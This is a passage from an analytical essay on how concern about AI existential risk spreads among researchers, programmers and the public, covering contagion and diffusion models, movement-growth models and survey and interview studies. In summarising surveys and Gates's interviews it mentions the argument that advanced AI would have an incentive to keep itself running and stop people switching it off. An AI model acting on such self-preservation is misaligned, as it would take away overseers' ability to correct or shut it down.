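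If engineers decide this way, the strike website that a LessWrong member suggested in 2012 was a sensible idea, because it would have shown hesitant programmers how many others were ready to strike. Its anonymity might have weakened the effect, since a stranger's promise is less convincing than a colleague's.

In Granovetter's model, everyone in the crowd can see everyone else. Damon Centola and Michael Macy applied the idea to networks, where people see only their own contacts. They used the term "complex contagion" for anything a person adopts only after several contacts have, and concluded that it needs clusters to spread, meaning groups in which a person's contacts also know one another.

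In a small example, eight engineers, A to H, sit in order around a table. Each knows the two people on either side and will refuse a project only after two contacts have refused. A and B refuse first.

1. C knows both A and B, so C refuses. H, on the other side, does the same. D and G each know only one person who has refused, so they wait.
2. D now knows two refusers, B and C, and G knows A and H. Both refuse.
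3. E and F each know three people who have refused, and they join in. All eight have now refused.

If the same people sit in two facing rows of four, and each knows everyone opposite but nobody in their own row, they still have four contacts each. Suppose A sits in one row, B sits in the other, and both refuse. Each of the other six knows only one of them, which isn't enough to make anyone else refuse. If one contact were enough, ideas would spread faster in the rows, with everyone refusing after one round instead of two. The outcome also depends on who refuses first. If A and B were in the same row, all four people opposite would know both, and everyone would refuse within two rounds.

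*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested the idea on 1,528 people from health websites. Each participant had an anonymous profile and six or eight "health buddies", whom they could not contact. Centola randomly placed people either in a clustered network, where buddies had other buddies in common, or in a network with the same number of buddies per person but random links. In each network, one member started by inviting their buddies to register for a health forum that nobody outside the study knew about. Whenever someone registered, that person's buddies received an email from the study.

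Centola ran six pairs of networks for three weeks each. Registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks as in the random ones, and reached an average of 53.77% of people, compared with 38.26%. People were significantly more likely to register after two messages than after one. A third message raised the likelihood by less, and further messages had no detectable effect, possibly because few people received that many.

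The network structure must have caused the difference, because everything else was random. But registering for a free forum is a small step, and the buddies were strangers. Registration in the random networks was also far higher than a strict threshold allows. Each trial started with one person, so nobody would have registered if everyone had needed two registered contacts first, but more than a third of people in those networks did.

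In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) model people like these, who sometimes act after one contact and are more likely to act after several. Contacts who know each other reinforce a message, but they also send it to people who have already adopted it. Scattered contacts provide less reinforcement but reach more new people. In simulations, clustered networks reached at least 5% more of the population than random networks in at most 22% of the combinations of probabilities tested. This happened only when reinforcement nearly doubled the chance of adoption or raised it further, and field studies of peer influence rarely find an effect that large. In most other combinations, random networks did as well or better. Wan and colleagues think Centola's experiment happened to meet the conditions that favour clusters, because his participants had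 few contacts and probably influenced each other only briefly.

The 22% is a share of settings in a model, so it doesn't mean that clusters help in 22% of real decisions. Clusters help most when hardly anyone acts after one contact and nearly everyone acts after several. Resigning from an AI company probably meets only the first condition, because few people would do it after talking to one colleague who had, and most still wouldn't after talking to three. When both probabilities are that low and influence is brief, the action barely spreads in either kind of network.

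How long adopters stay influential also makes a large difference. In a random network where everyone has 20 contacts, Wan and colleagues' formula gives a tipping point of about a 5.3% chance of adoption per exposure for an idea without reinforcement, if each adopter influences others for one round. If adopters stay influential for five rounds, the tipping point falls to 1.1%. Someone who argues for AI safety on a forum every week can therefore spread the idea as effectively as someone who shares a video once, even if each post is much less persuasive.

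The same idea may also spread differently among different people. In the model from *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks* (2023), a belief spreads as a simple contagion if it fits what people already think and as a complex contagion if it belongs to a rival set of beliefs. A science-fiction reader might accept the warning about AI after one good essay, but an AI researcher who has thought of the field as plainly beneficial for ten years would have to give up more of their existing beliefs, and might need to hear the warning from several colleagues.

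Data from ordinary online networks are consistent with this but can't confirm it. *Network effects and personal influences* reports that members of one online network were more likely to adopt something when more of their contacts had, and when those contacts were closely connected to each other. But friends tend to be alike, so some members would have adopted it without their contacts' influence.

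### A benefit nobody can see

The sociologist Everett Rogers paid more attention to what spreads than to the network. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), he drew on hundreds of studies of how farmers, doctors and others took up new practices. He argued that an innovation spreads faster if it seems better than what people have now, fits their values and habits, is easy to understand, and can be tried on a small scale, and if people can see how it worked for others.

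The warning about AI does badly on most of these counts. Programmers who accept it have to worry about their own trade, and the full argument has six premises. Nobody can try out a world in which AI development is slower. The biggest difficulty is that the benefit is a catastrophe that doesn't happen. Rogers called things like vaccination preventive innovations and noted that they spread slowly for this reason. A vaccinated person can at least see unvaccinated people fall ill, and a company that buys a security tool can read about rivals that were hacked. With AI there is only one world to observe, so if no catastrophe comes, it will be hard to tell whether safety work prevented it or there was never any danger.

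Advocates can avoid some of these difficulties by offering people something to adopt other than a belief in catastrophe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* offered puzzles that researchers could try for a few weeks and whose results their colleagues could read. Rogers's account suggests that such puzzles should spread through the profession faster than the belief. Signing an open statement is also visible to others, so it can influence them in a way that quietly turning down a job offer cannot.

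His account is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because almost any success turns out to have had some advantage. Researchers in his tradition also took an S-shaped curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, as a sign that people were persuading each other. Goel, Anderson and colleagues point out that advertising and news coverage can produce the same curve. In their Twitter sample, a chain that came almost entirely from one broadcast had a growth curve nearly identical to that of the most branching chain. A surge of concern about AI after ChatGPT's release is therefore not evidence that concerned people were persuading their friends.

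### Awareness and inclination

Advocates have also made models, and two of the most influential come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who work on AI risk. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) places everyone on two scales, awareness and inclination. Awareness is how much a person knows about a movement, and inclination is how favourably they see it, or would see it if they knew more. Supporters score high on both, while opponents know a lot about the movement but dislike it.

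A movement can end in four ways. It may have enough people to do its work and stop growing, collapse, win general acceptance, or settle into a lasting controversy in which most people know about it and disagree. If its final size is fixed, a new recruit only makes it grow sooner, and Cotton-Barratt gives the gain as

benefit = (final size − current size) × time gained

Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will end up with 100,000. Ten extra recruits put it one day ahead, which is worth 90,000 person-days of work, or about 250 years. Each recruit is therefore worth about 25 years. With a final size of 20,000, each would be worth 2.5 years, and with 10 million, 2,500 years. In this case publicity, which makes more people aware, is more effective than advocacy, which reaches fewer people and tries to make them more favourable.

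The answer can change if a campaign affects the movement's final size. Suppose the movement is heading for a million members, and a stunt brings in 300 people at once but permanently puts off 1% of those who might have joined. At the movement's current size, that 1% is only 100 people, so the stunt gains more members than it loses, but the loss eventually grows to 10,000. The 300 recruits put the movement a month ahead, which adds about 81,000 person-years of work. The loss of 10,000 members cancels that gain within about eight years of the movement reaching full size, and within twenty years the work lost is more than twice the work gained.

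Small changes in inclination can also have large effects, because supporters come from the far end of the range of opinion. Suppose attitudes are normally distributed and people join only if they are at least 3.8 standard deviations more favourable than average. About 72,000 people out of a billion would qualify. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 would add another 35,000.

From this, Cotton-Barratt concluded that effective altruists should generally prefer advocacy to publicity and avoid needless controversy. The estimates behind this advice are very rough. He valued a noticeable improvement in one person's opinion at about $600,000 of work, but only $150,000 if such improvements fade over time. He valued a new member at $300,000, so whether gaining a member is worth more than improving an opinion depends on how fast opinions fade. He called the figures "basically pulled out of my head" but would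 have been mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten. When he posted the paper on a forum, one reader replied that an error that large wouldn't surprise them.

The paper also lists conditions under which awareness should come first, and AI risk may meet two of them. One is that early work matters much more than later work. The stunt in the example does worse only in the long run, so someone who thinks the next five years will be decisive for AI has reason to go ahead with it, unless success depends on political agreement that the stunt would make harder. The other is that inclination is much harder to change than awareness. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* says in a footnote that inclination seems harder to change, so the organisation concentrates on informing people who are already favourable. This approach keeps Cotton-Barratt's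 two scales but largely gives up on persuading unsympathetic people.

The model also assumes that a movement's own members cause most of its growth, which fits AI risk badly. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that recruiting people early could matter much less if an outside event, such as the uptake of a new technology, causes the growth. ChatGPT was such an event. Recruiting someone in 2015 didn't make the surge of interest in late 2022 happen sooner, although early recruits may have affected what newcomers found when they arrived.

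In November 2017, he added a foreword saying that he still agreed with the paper's points but had left out the effort of coordinating a large movement. Because of that effort, a movement twice the size might be much less than twice as valuable. People also differ greatly in how much they can contribute to a problem, so for some problems the best community might be quite small, with most of the people who are very well placed to help and few others. His main example, global poverty, had obscured this because more donors help there at almost any movement size. The reservation applies more to technical work on AI safety, which needs rarer skills, than to a campaign for legislation, where every additional voter helps.

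He also thought that work on existential risk attracted little attention because there was too little credible work to point to, and that doing more would be among the best ways to grow the field. He held this view the year before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out, and it is consistent with Karnofsky's complaint that the Singularity Institute had few achievements an outsider could recognise.

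### Fidelity

The other model describes how ideas change as they spread. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) compares this to the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line and it comes out garbled. Fidelity is how much of an idea's detail and qualification survives. It depends on how many ideas a medium has room for, how deeply it can treat them, whether the setting encourages people to change their minds, and whether the speaker can correct misunderstandings. A long conversation does well on all four factors, unlike a political argument on Twitter, which fails on all of them.

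Vaughan's main example is "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The philosophers who developed the idea wrote at length about when it made sense, but newspapers turned it into headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The Centre for Effective Altruism responded by putting less effort into mass media and more into books, podcasts and meetings. According to *EA will likely get more attention soon*, most effective altruist organisations then sought little or no coverage for several years.

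Most chains of online sharing stop after one step, and someone who reposts a link passes on an exact copy, so the whispering game is a poor comparison. Nearly all the distortion happens when somebody first condenses the argument into a headline or a one-minute clip. Vaughan partly recognises this, and says that the problem for effective altruism is mostly a loss of context rather than a garbled message. A campaign that wants to protect its message should therefore worry more about who writes the first short version than about how far that version spreads.

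Critics within the movement accept that conversations and books carry more detail, but disagree that organisations should therefore stay off mass and social media. They argue that people will discuss the idea there anyway, and that if those who know it best keep quiet, the public will learn it from opponents or half-informed supporters and have to unlearn that version later. In *Revisiting EA's media policy*, Arepo (2022) complained that the movement had adopted its caution too quickly and without discussing the downsides. The Centre's new head of communications, Shakeel Hashim, largely agreed and planned to deal with the media much more actively.

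This reply is strongest for subjects already in the news. If advocates had stayed silent about AI risk in 2005, it would mostly have gone undiscussed. Today someone will explain the risk to the public whether or not advocates do.

Communicators also have to weigh fidelity against reach. Suppose 10,000 people read an essay and half of them can explain the argument afterwards, while a million people watch a video and only 5% can. The video leaves ten times as many people able to explain the argument, 50,000 against 5,000. The other 950,000 viewers come away with a vague idea, a wrong one or none, and whether that matters depends on what they do as a result. A viewer who thinks the danger is robots with guns may still support sensible laws, while an investor who remembers only that AI will be immensely powerful may put money into building it.

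### Predictions for a forum, a profession and a video

The models give different predictions for a close-knit forum like the early LessWrong, for AI researchers linked by employers and conferences, and for a video with millions of views. Any of these predictions could be wrong.

| Model | Close-knit forum | Professional network | Viral video | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple contagion | Members hear quickly, then mostly tell each other what they know | A few people with contacts at many labs carry the idea between them | Reaches the most people, nearly all directly from the creator | A second contact persuades people much more often than the first |
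| Complex contagion | More members act, because they see several others acting | The idea wins over one lab at a time and stalls where labs share few contacts | Many people hear, few act | Isolated people act as often as those with several active contacts |
| Rogers | The idea does well because it fits members' existing beliefs | Research problems spread faster than belief in catastrophe | Visible acts such as signing spread better than private ones | Making an action easier to see or try doesn't increase uptake |
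| Awareness and inclination | Growth is slow, with few opponents | Attitudes of informed researchers shape those of newcomers | Brings recruits now, and costs more later if it irritates people | People put off by a first encounter later join as often as everyone else |
| Fidelity | Members can explain the argument and its weak points | Papers and conversations keep most of the detail | Viewers remember the conclusion and lose the qualifications | Viewers explain the argument as well as similar people who read about it |

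LessWrong offers a partial test of the complex contagion row, and the result does not support the model. Members had years of contact with other people who took AI risk seriously, yet most of those who reported their donations in 2012 had given nothing. Members may rarely have seen each other donate, or giving money may have a high threshold. But the model predicts nothing if every failure can be explained by a higher threshold, so researchers would have to measure the thresholds first.

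The sources in the table disagree most about the video. The National Academy of Sciences' *Well-connected members of tight-knit groups spread controversial ideas* (2021) describes a model by Douglas Guilbeault and Centola in which controversial ideas spread more readily from small supportive groups than from influencers with huge followings. Goel's measurements show that popular content comes mostly from big accounts. Both can be right, because reposting a music video takes little effort and isn't controversial. A campaign might need a video to make people aware and a group to get them to act.

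An advocacy group could test this fairly cheaply by inviting 1,000 students to a course on AI safety. It would choose at random, for each university, whether to invite groups of friends or students who don't know one another, and then count how many invited students and how many of their uninvited friends enrol. If groups of friends enrol at a much higher rate, reinforcement matters for this kind of decision. If students who don't know one another enrol just as often and bring in more new people, the advocacy group would do better to spread its invitations widely.

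## Surveys of who has heard the warning and who accepts it

Surveys can show roughly how far the warning about AI risk has spread. Pollsters have questioned AI researchers in some depth and the public in short polls, but they have asked working programmers very little about the risk.

### How likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the latest published round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. One randomly chosen group of respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".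 Their median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

Another group estimated the probability of the same outcome from one cause only, people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, compared with 5% for the first group, even though the outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from AI by any route. The two groups differed much less than the medians suggest, since 47% of the first and 51% of the second gave a figure of at least 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them choose 10% or above. The 5% in the headlines is good evidence that researchers don't dismiss the danger, but it is a poor measure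 of how worried they are and an even poorer measure of how great the danger is.

Some critics suspected that researchers who were worried about AI had replied at a higher rate. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The figure therefore can't be due to worried researchers being more likely to reply. Self-selection can have a very large effect in other settings. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard gave a median of about 50% before the event began.

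A researcher who accepts a 5% chance of disaster may still not want to work on preventing it. Grace and colleagues also described to respondents Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may follow people's instructions to the letter without doing what they meant. Of those asked, 54% called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems.

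In 2023, 70% of the researchers surveyed wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. The figure had already reached 68% by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the later surge in publicity cannot explain most of the increase. Technical papers such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* may have contributed, as may rapid progress in AI or the arrival of newcomers with different views. The publicity of 2023 does not seem to have made researchers more pessimistic. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

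These figures are now old. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, and in October 2025 it said the results were still to come. In November 2026, Kauk still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark.

One newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses "catastrophic" for much smaller events. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged that 18 of them had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count, so a sufficiently costly cyberattack would qualify even if nobody died. The result therefore can't be compared with AI Impacts' 5%.

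### What worries researchers most

Asking people how likely extinction is directs their attention to extinction. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026) criticised the 2023 survey for its framing and instead asked researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. They sorted 3,718 answers from June and July 2024 by hand. Malicious use came first, with 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than named hype (5.1%) or the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4%).

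The 3.4% is a strict count. A further 4% were most worried about alignment and control, meaning whether AI will act in line with human values and stay under human control. Three smaller categories (advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment) total 4.6%. Together the five categories cover at most 12% of answers, and probably fewer, because the team could put one answer into several categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges the larger group worried about control in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* but still considers such fears a small part of the picture.

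The sample is also weaker than its size suggests. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive, without offering payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the final analysis included only 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited.

Even so, the two surveys are consistent. Somebody can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about fake news, which is already spreading. In AI Impacts' survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario listed. Many researchers give the warning some credence, but it isn't prominent in most of their minds.

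### Whether doubters know the argument

Researchers who show little concern may have considered the argument and found it weak, or they may never have properly encountered it. Field (2025) tried to find out which in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, most of them authors from NeurIPS, a leading conference. About 10% (111 people) replied. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

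Of these respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone rated both of the first two statements, at least 20% agreed with both. Those views are compatible, since someone can think researchers should be concerned about the risks without thinking they are as serious as people generally claim.

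Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. One was instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any long-term goal gives an AI system a reason to keep itself running. Of those surveyed, 63% had at most heard of it, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem.

Field calls this gap striking, but specialists often don't know each other's vocabulary. In the same sample, 41% were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a topic in machine-learning textbooks. Also, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37% knew that term even a little, so at least 14% must have accepted something like the idea without really knowing the term.

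Respondents who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Other links were weaker. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts statistically for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

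Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. The correlation fits other explanations equally well. Researchers who find the subject silly have little reason to read about it, so doubt could cause the unfamiliarity. A person's job could also explain both, since AI safety researchers need to know these terms and many chose the work because they were already worried. About ten such people in a sample of 111 could produce much of a correlation this weak.

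The survey included a direct test of whether reading changes minds. Each respondent received one of four short passages at random:

- Stuart Russell's summary of why people fear that advanced AI will be misaligned
- a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that deals mainly with other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a WIRED article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which did not mention AGI or extinction and served as the comparison

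Respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The four passages had similar effects, though readers found Russell's the most convincing.

If ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear explanation from a respected colleague should have made some difference. But only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage, so the test could have detected only a large shift. Five minutes of reading also can't teach someone a literature. The 2023 survey's results are also mixed. Respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability, as we would expect from Field's explanation, but those who had hardly thought about the subject still gave extinction a median probability of 5%, so they didn't generally reject the warning outright.

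A better test would be to record new doctoral students' views on AI risk before they encounter the subject, and then track who goes on to read about it. If the sceptical students read much less than the others, doubt probably comes before the lack of reading.

People who accept the warning and people who reject it each suspect the other side of being poorly informed. In the 2023 survey, 55% of researchers thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

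### Working programmers

Evidence about ordinary programmers is very limited. The most relevant survey is from 2018, when Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked developers what they found exciting and dangerous about AI. Stack Overflow recruited most of the 101,592 respondents, who came from 183 countries, through its own website, emails and social media, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Developer Survey* (2018). Nearly 73% were more excited about the possibilities than worried about the dangers, 19% were more worried, and 8% had not given the matter much thought, according to Dice's *Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Scare Developers* (2018).

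In a survey reported in Computer Weekly's *Coders feel responsible for impact of artificial intelligence on society*, 28% of developers picked AI surpassing human intelligence as the most dangerous of four aspects of AI, just behind the 28.6% who picked algorithms making important decisions. The 28% figure is weak evidence of widespread concern, because 25% would have picked that option if everyone had answered at random. When asked what was most exciting about AI, 23% chose the same prospect. Stack Overflow also read the written comments and found "not much serious worry about Skynet", the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

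More recent surveys mostly ask about AI as a tool for writing software. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of 49,000 developers, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier (Tech Brew, 2025). JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) covers 24,534 developers, and its *Artificial Intelligence* page (2025) says their fears centre on "losing control". Quoting that phrase as evidence of concern about AI risk would be misleading, because the question was about AI in coding, and the other leading concerns were code quality, security and the developers' own sense of competence. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% of respondents were using AI agents, but 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely unattended.

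A programmer could have all of these worries without ever thinking about extinction, or could happily use agents all day and still expect AI to end humanity. No large survey seems to have asked working programmers how likely they think human extinction from AI is, so nobody knows whether two decades of forum posts, essays and talks have changed what most of them believe. Stack Overflow could easily find out by adding AI Impacts' extinction question to its annual survey.

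### What the public thinks of first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with public awareness of AI risk, has repeatedly asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. The question doesn't mention AI, so it can't prompt anyone to name it. The group counts people as aware if they mention AI or something similar, such as "robots" or "computers", but not if they only mention "technology".

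The results below come from Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The group surveyed about 300 fluent English-speaking adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The last column gives the 95% margin of sampling error for samples of that size.

| Date | Share naming AI | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 5–10% |
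| April 2023 | 12% | 9–16% |
| April 2024 | 15% | 11–19% |
| December 2025 | 24% | 20–29% |
| 2026, after the summer | 34% | 29–40% |

Chance can't explain a rise from 7% to 34%. The claim in the post's title that the curve is "steepening" is less certain. The share rose by about half a percentage point a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about one point a month after that, but the samples are so small that the difference could easily be chance. The range in the table also holds only if Prolific's members resemble the public, and they may well know more about AI than most people because they do paid tasks online. Otto, who posted the 24% result, called the method rough, noted that some people did not take the questions seriously, and did not think the figure very meaningful by itself.

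The Observatory's measure of awareness requires more than having heard the claim. A person who knows the argument well but lists nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid counts as unaware. The measure can also overstate awareness, since someone who can't think of a third answer may write "robots" because of a film.

The figures are much higher when pollsters raise the subject themselves. In a 2023 US poll, around 70% of respondents agreed with the warning. People can agree with a question like this even if they had never heard the idea before. They don't have to rank it against anything else, and agreeing commits them to nothing. The poll is three years older than the 34% result and asked something different, so the two figures don't show that people have stopped believing the warning.

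Many people probably have no settled opinion about AI risk for a poll to measure. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million, like the difference between 5% and one in 20 million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of some unlikely events as examples.

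Questions that make people choose between concerns give the lowest figures. The Seismic Foundation, for example, found that the public ranks existential risk last among possible concerns about AI. Everyday problems are easier to picture. O'Donovan and colleagues report that when people in Britain chose from a list of AI's possible negative effects in 2023, their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, followed by worse customer service. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that forecasters overestimated how much public attention AI as a whole would get in 2025.

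One person can be counted in some of these figures and not in others. Dominik, the insurance programmer who accepts the argument but worries about his mortgage, would be among the 70% who agree when asked. He might be among the 34%, depending on what else came to mind that day. A poll about people's biggest worries would not count him as worried about AI. An advocate raising money for publicity can quote the 34% to show how many people still don't think of AI, while a colleague lobbying a politician can quote the 70%. Both would be accurate, but the ranking questions are probably the better guide to how people will vote or what they will give up.

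### What caused the rise

The Observatory ran its first survey within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so it has no data from before the release. GPT-4 and the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause followed in the next few months. Later in 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its statement, signed by famous scientists, and governments began to discuss regulation. Any of these events could have led people to write "AI" on a list of threats. The Observatory's post suggests that the increase during 2026 came from faster progress in AI and what it calls the "rogue AI summer", along with heavy media coverage. This is only a guess, but the Observatory credits events even though it would benefit from crediting awareness campaigns.

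The effects of campaigns are also hard to separate from the effects of events. Advocacy groups organised both 2023 statements, and journalists probably covered them more because ChatGPT had already made AI a big story. The same statements might have attracted little notice in 2021. Without the statements, ChatGPT might have made people think about cheating at school and losing their jobs rather than about extinction.

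AI systems may now also influence people's views of AI risk. Kauk put AI Impacts' extinction question to 241 language models in November 2026, and their median answer was 10%, twice the researchers' figure. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, so someone who consults several chatbots may think there is a consensus that human experts don't have. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters, so some of what people learn from chatbots may be old survey results.

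Every group of Americans was exposed to the products, the news or the letters during these years, so there is no comparison group. An advocacy group could still measure the effect of a new campaign by advertising in randomly chosen cities and asking the Observatory's question there and in other cities, before and after the campaign. News and new products would reach all the cities, so any extra rise in the cities with adverts would be the campaign's effect. The surveys would have to be much bigger than the Observatory's. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 34% and 39%, the group would need at least 1,450 people in each set of cities.

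## Experiments and interviews on what changes minds

The short passages in Field's survey hardly changed the views of the machine-learning researchers who read them. But readers can't raise objections with a passage, and a researcher who rejects the first step of an argument gets little out of the rest. Vael Gates, who works on getting AI researchers interested in safety, tried conversations instead.

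### Interviews with AI researchers

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates asked each one when humanity might build AI that could do every current job, and then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. This is instrumental convergence, though Gates did not use the term.

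The researchers were split on both arguments. Those who rejected the first said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that tests would catch faults before release, that nobody would give a system such a badly chosen goal, or that alignment didn't need to be perfect. Some pointed out that people have alignment problems too. Those who rejected the second mostly said that designers wouldn't create such an incentive, or that human or AI overseers would step in. Seventeen researchers were more worried about people misusing AI.

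Several of these objections assume that somebody competent will deal with the problem, and many of the researchers thought that companies, governments or society had it under control. Others doubted that the problem would ever arise. Thirty people said at some point in the conversation that AI of this kind would never arrive, though nine of them also gave a date for it. Four of the nine put it more than 200 years away.

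Gates asked 55 people whether they would work on the problem themselves, and 13 (24%) were potentially interested. The true share was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive. Some of those who said no wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems.

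Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work, both high rates for a single conversation with a stranger.

They are also hard to interpret. Gates asked a yes-or-no question about whether the interview had a lasting effect, but didn't ask in which direction, so a researcher who had become surer that the argument was weak could truthfully answer yes. Some may have said yes out of politeness, because the question came from Gates, who had given each of them up to an hour of friendly attention. Gates also had no comparison group of similar researchers who had not been interviewed. AI can change a lot in half a year, and people whose views had shifted for other reasons may have credited the interview because it was the obvious explanation.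 ChatGPT can't be one of those reasons, since OpenAI released it after the follow-up.

One result supports the 51% figure. At the end of the interview, Gates asked some people whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 of 58 said they had. Those 24 were more likely than the others to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49 among the 50 people who answered both questions). So the answers did not just reflect a passing mood, though some people may have said yes both times out of politeness.

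Gates was also surprised that none of the people who did something new at work had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. This could easily be chance, since only about 12 people reported a new action and only 13 had expressed interest, but it might also mean that stated interest is a poor guide to action.

A comparison group would have taken little extra work. Gates could have invited twice as many researchers, interviewed a random half of them, and asked everyone the same questions about AI before the interviews and six months later. About 97 people in each half would have been enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points in the share who became more concerned.

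### What researchers like to read

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) tested written and recorded introductions to AI safety. About 28 randomly selected authors from machine-learning conferences went through eight of them and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The researchers preferred technical material that machine-learning researchers had produced for their colleagues. *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, came first with an average liking score of 5.7. Gates's own talk about the interviews came second with 5.4, but the difference could be due to chance. A talk by Carlsmith on his argument for AI risk came last, just behind an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard. Both are popular with effective altruists. In written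 comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers, and objected to philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

Steinhardt's posts scored highest, but advocates who read the study on LessWrong thought this might be because the posts contain little that a sceptic would dispute. The posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction. One reader of Gates and Burns pointed out that an article that wasn't about AI risk at all could have won. Nobody asked the researchers how far each piece had changed their minds. Another reader guessed that most researchers would finish Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, while those who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real field and why some people feared a catastrophe.

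Factors besides the content may also have affected the scores. Everyone received the material in the same order, and Carlsmith and Cotra came straight after Steinhardt, which may have made their pieces look worse. The authors' names were visible, so some researchers may have dismissed arguments as "speculative" that they would have accepted from a famous colleague. One reader proposed repeating the study with the names swapped. The researchers also knew that Gates was running the study and had not yet paid them, although Gates thought they had been quite willing to criticise.

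The result started an argument about honesty. One reader suggested beginning with ideas that fit what researchers already believe, then letting them work out the implications over some months. Another found this frightening, because the same technique would work just as well for a false claim. The first replied that they would be happy for sceptics to use it on them, and that if both sides used it, the truest arguments should win. This defence is reasonable if the listener eventually hears the contested claim and can reject it. If the introduction omits extinction, it may attract researchers who never agree that there is a catastrophe to prevent, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* probably did.

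### News articles and videos

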